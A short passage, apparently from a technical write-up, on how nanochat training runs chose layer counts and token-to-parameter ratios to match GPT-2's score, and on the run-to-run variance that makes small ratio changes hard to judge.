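None of the five runs used the compute-optimal ratio of 10.5. Wang says the speed run used a ratio of 8 to save time at the expense of FLOP efficiency. Karpathy explains in nanochat that GPT-2's score lies between what the 24-layer and 26-layer models reach at 10.5, and that a 25-layer model's width would not divide evenly among its attention heads. Matching GPT-2 therefore means training 24 layers slightly longer than the optimum or 26 layers slightly less. The first run used 24 layers and the next two used 26. On the new text, 24 layers reached GPT-2's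 score even with less training than the optimum.

Small changes in the ratio are also hard to judge from the score, because scores vary between runs with identical settings. Karpathy repeated the run of 3 March seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven scored below GPT-2's 0.2565.
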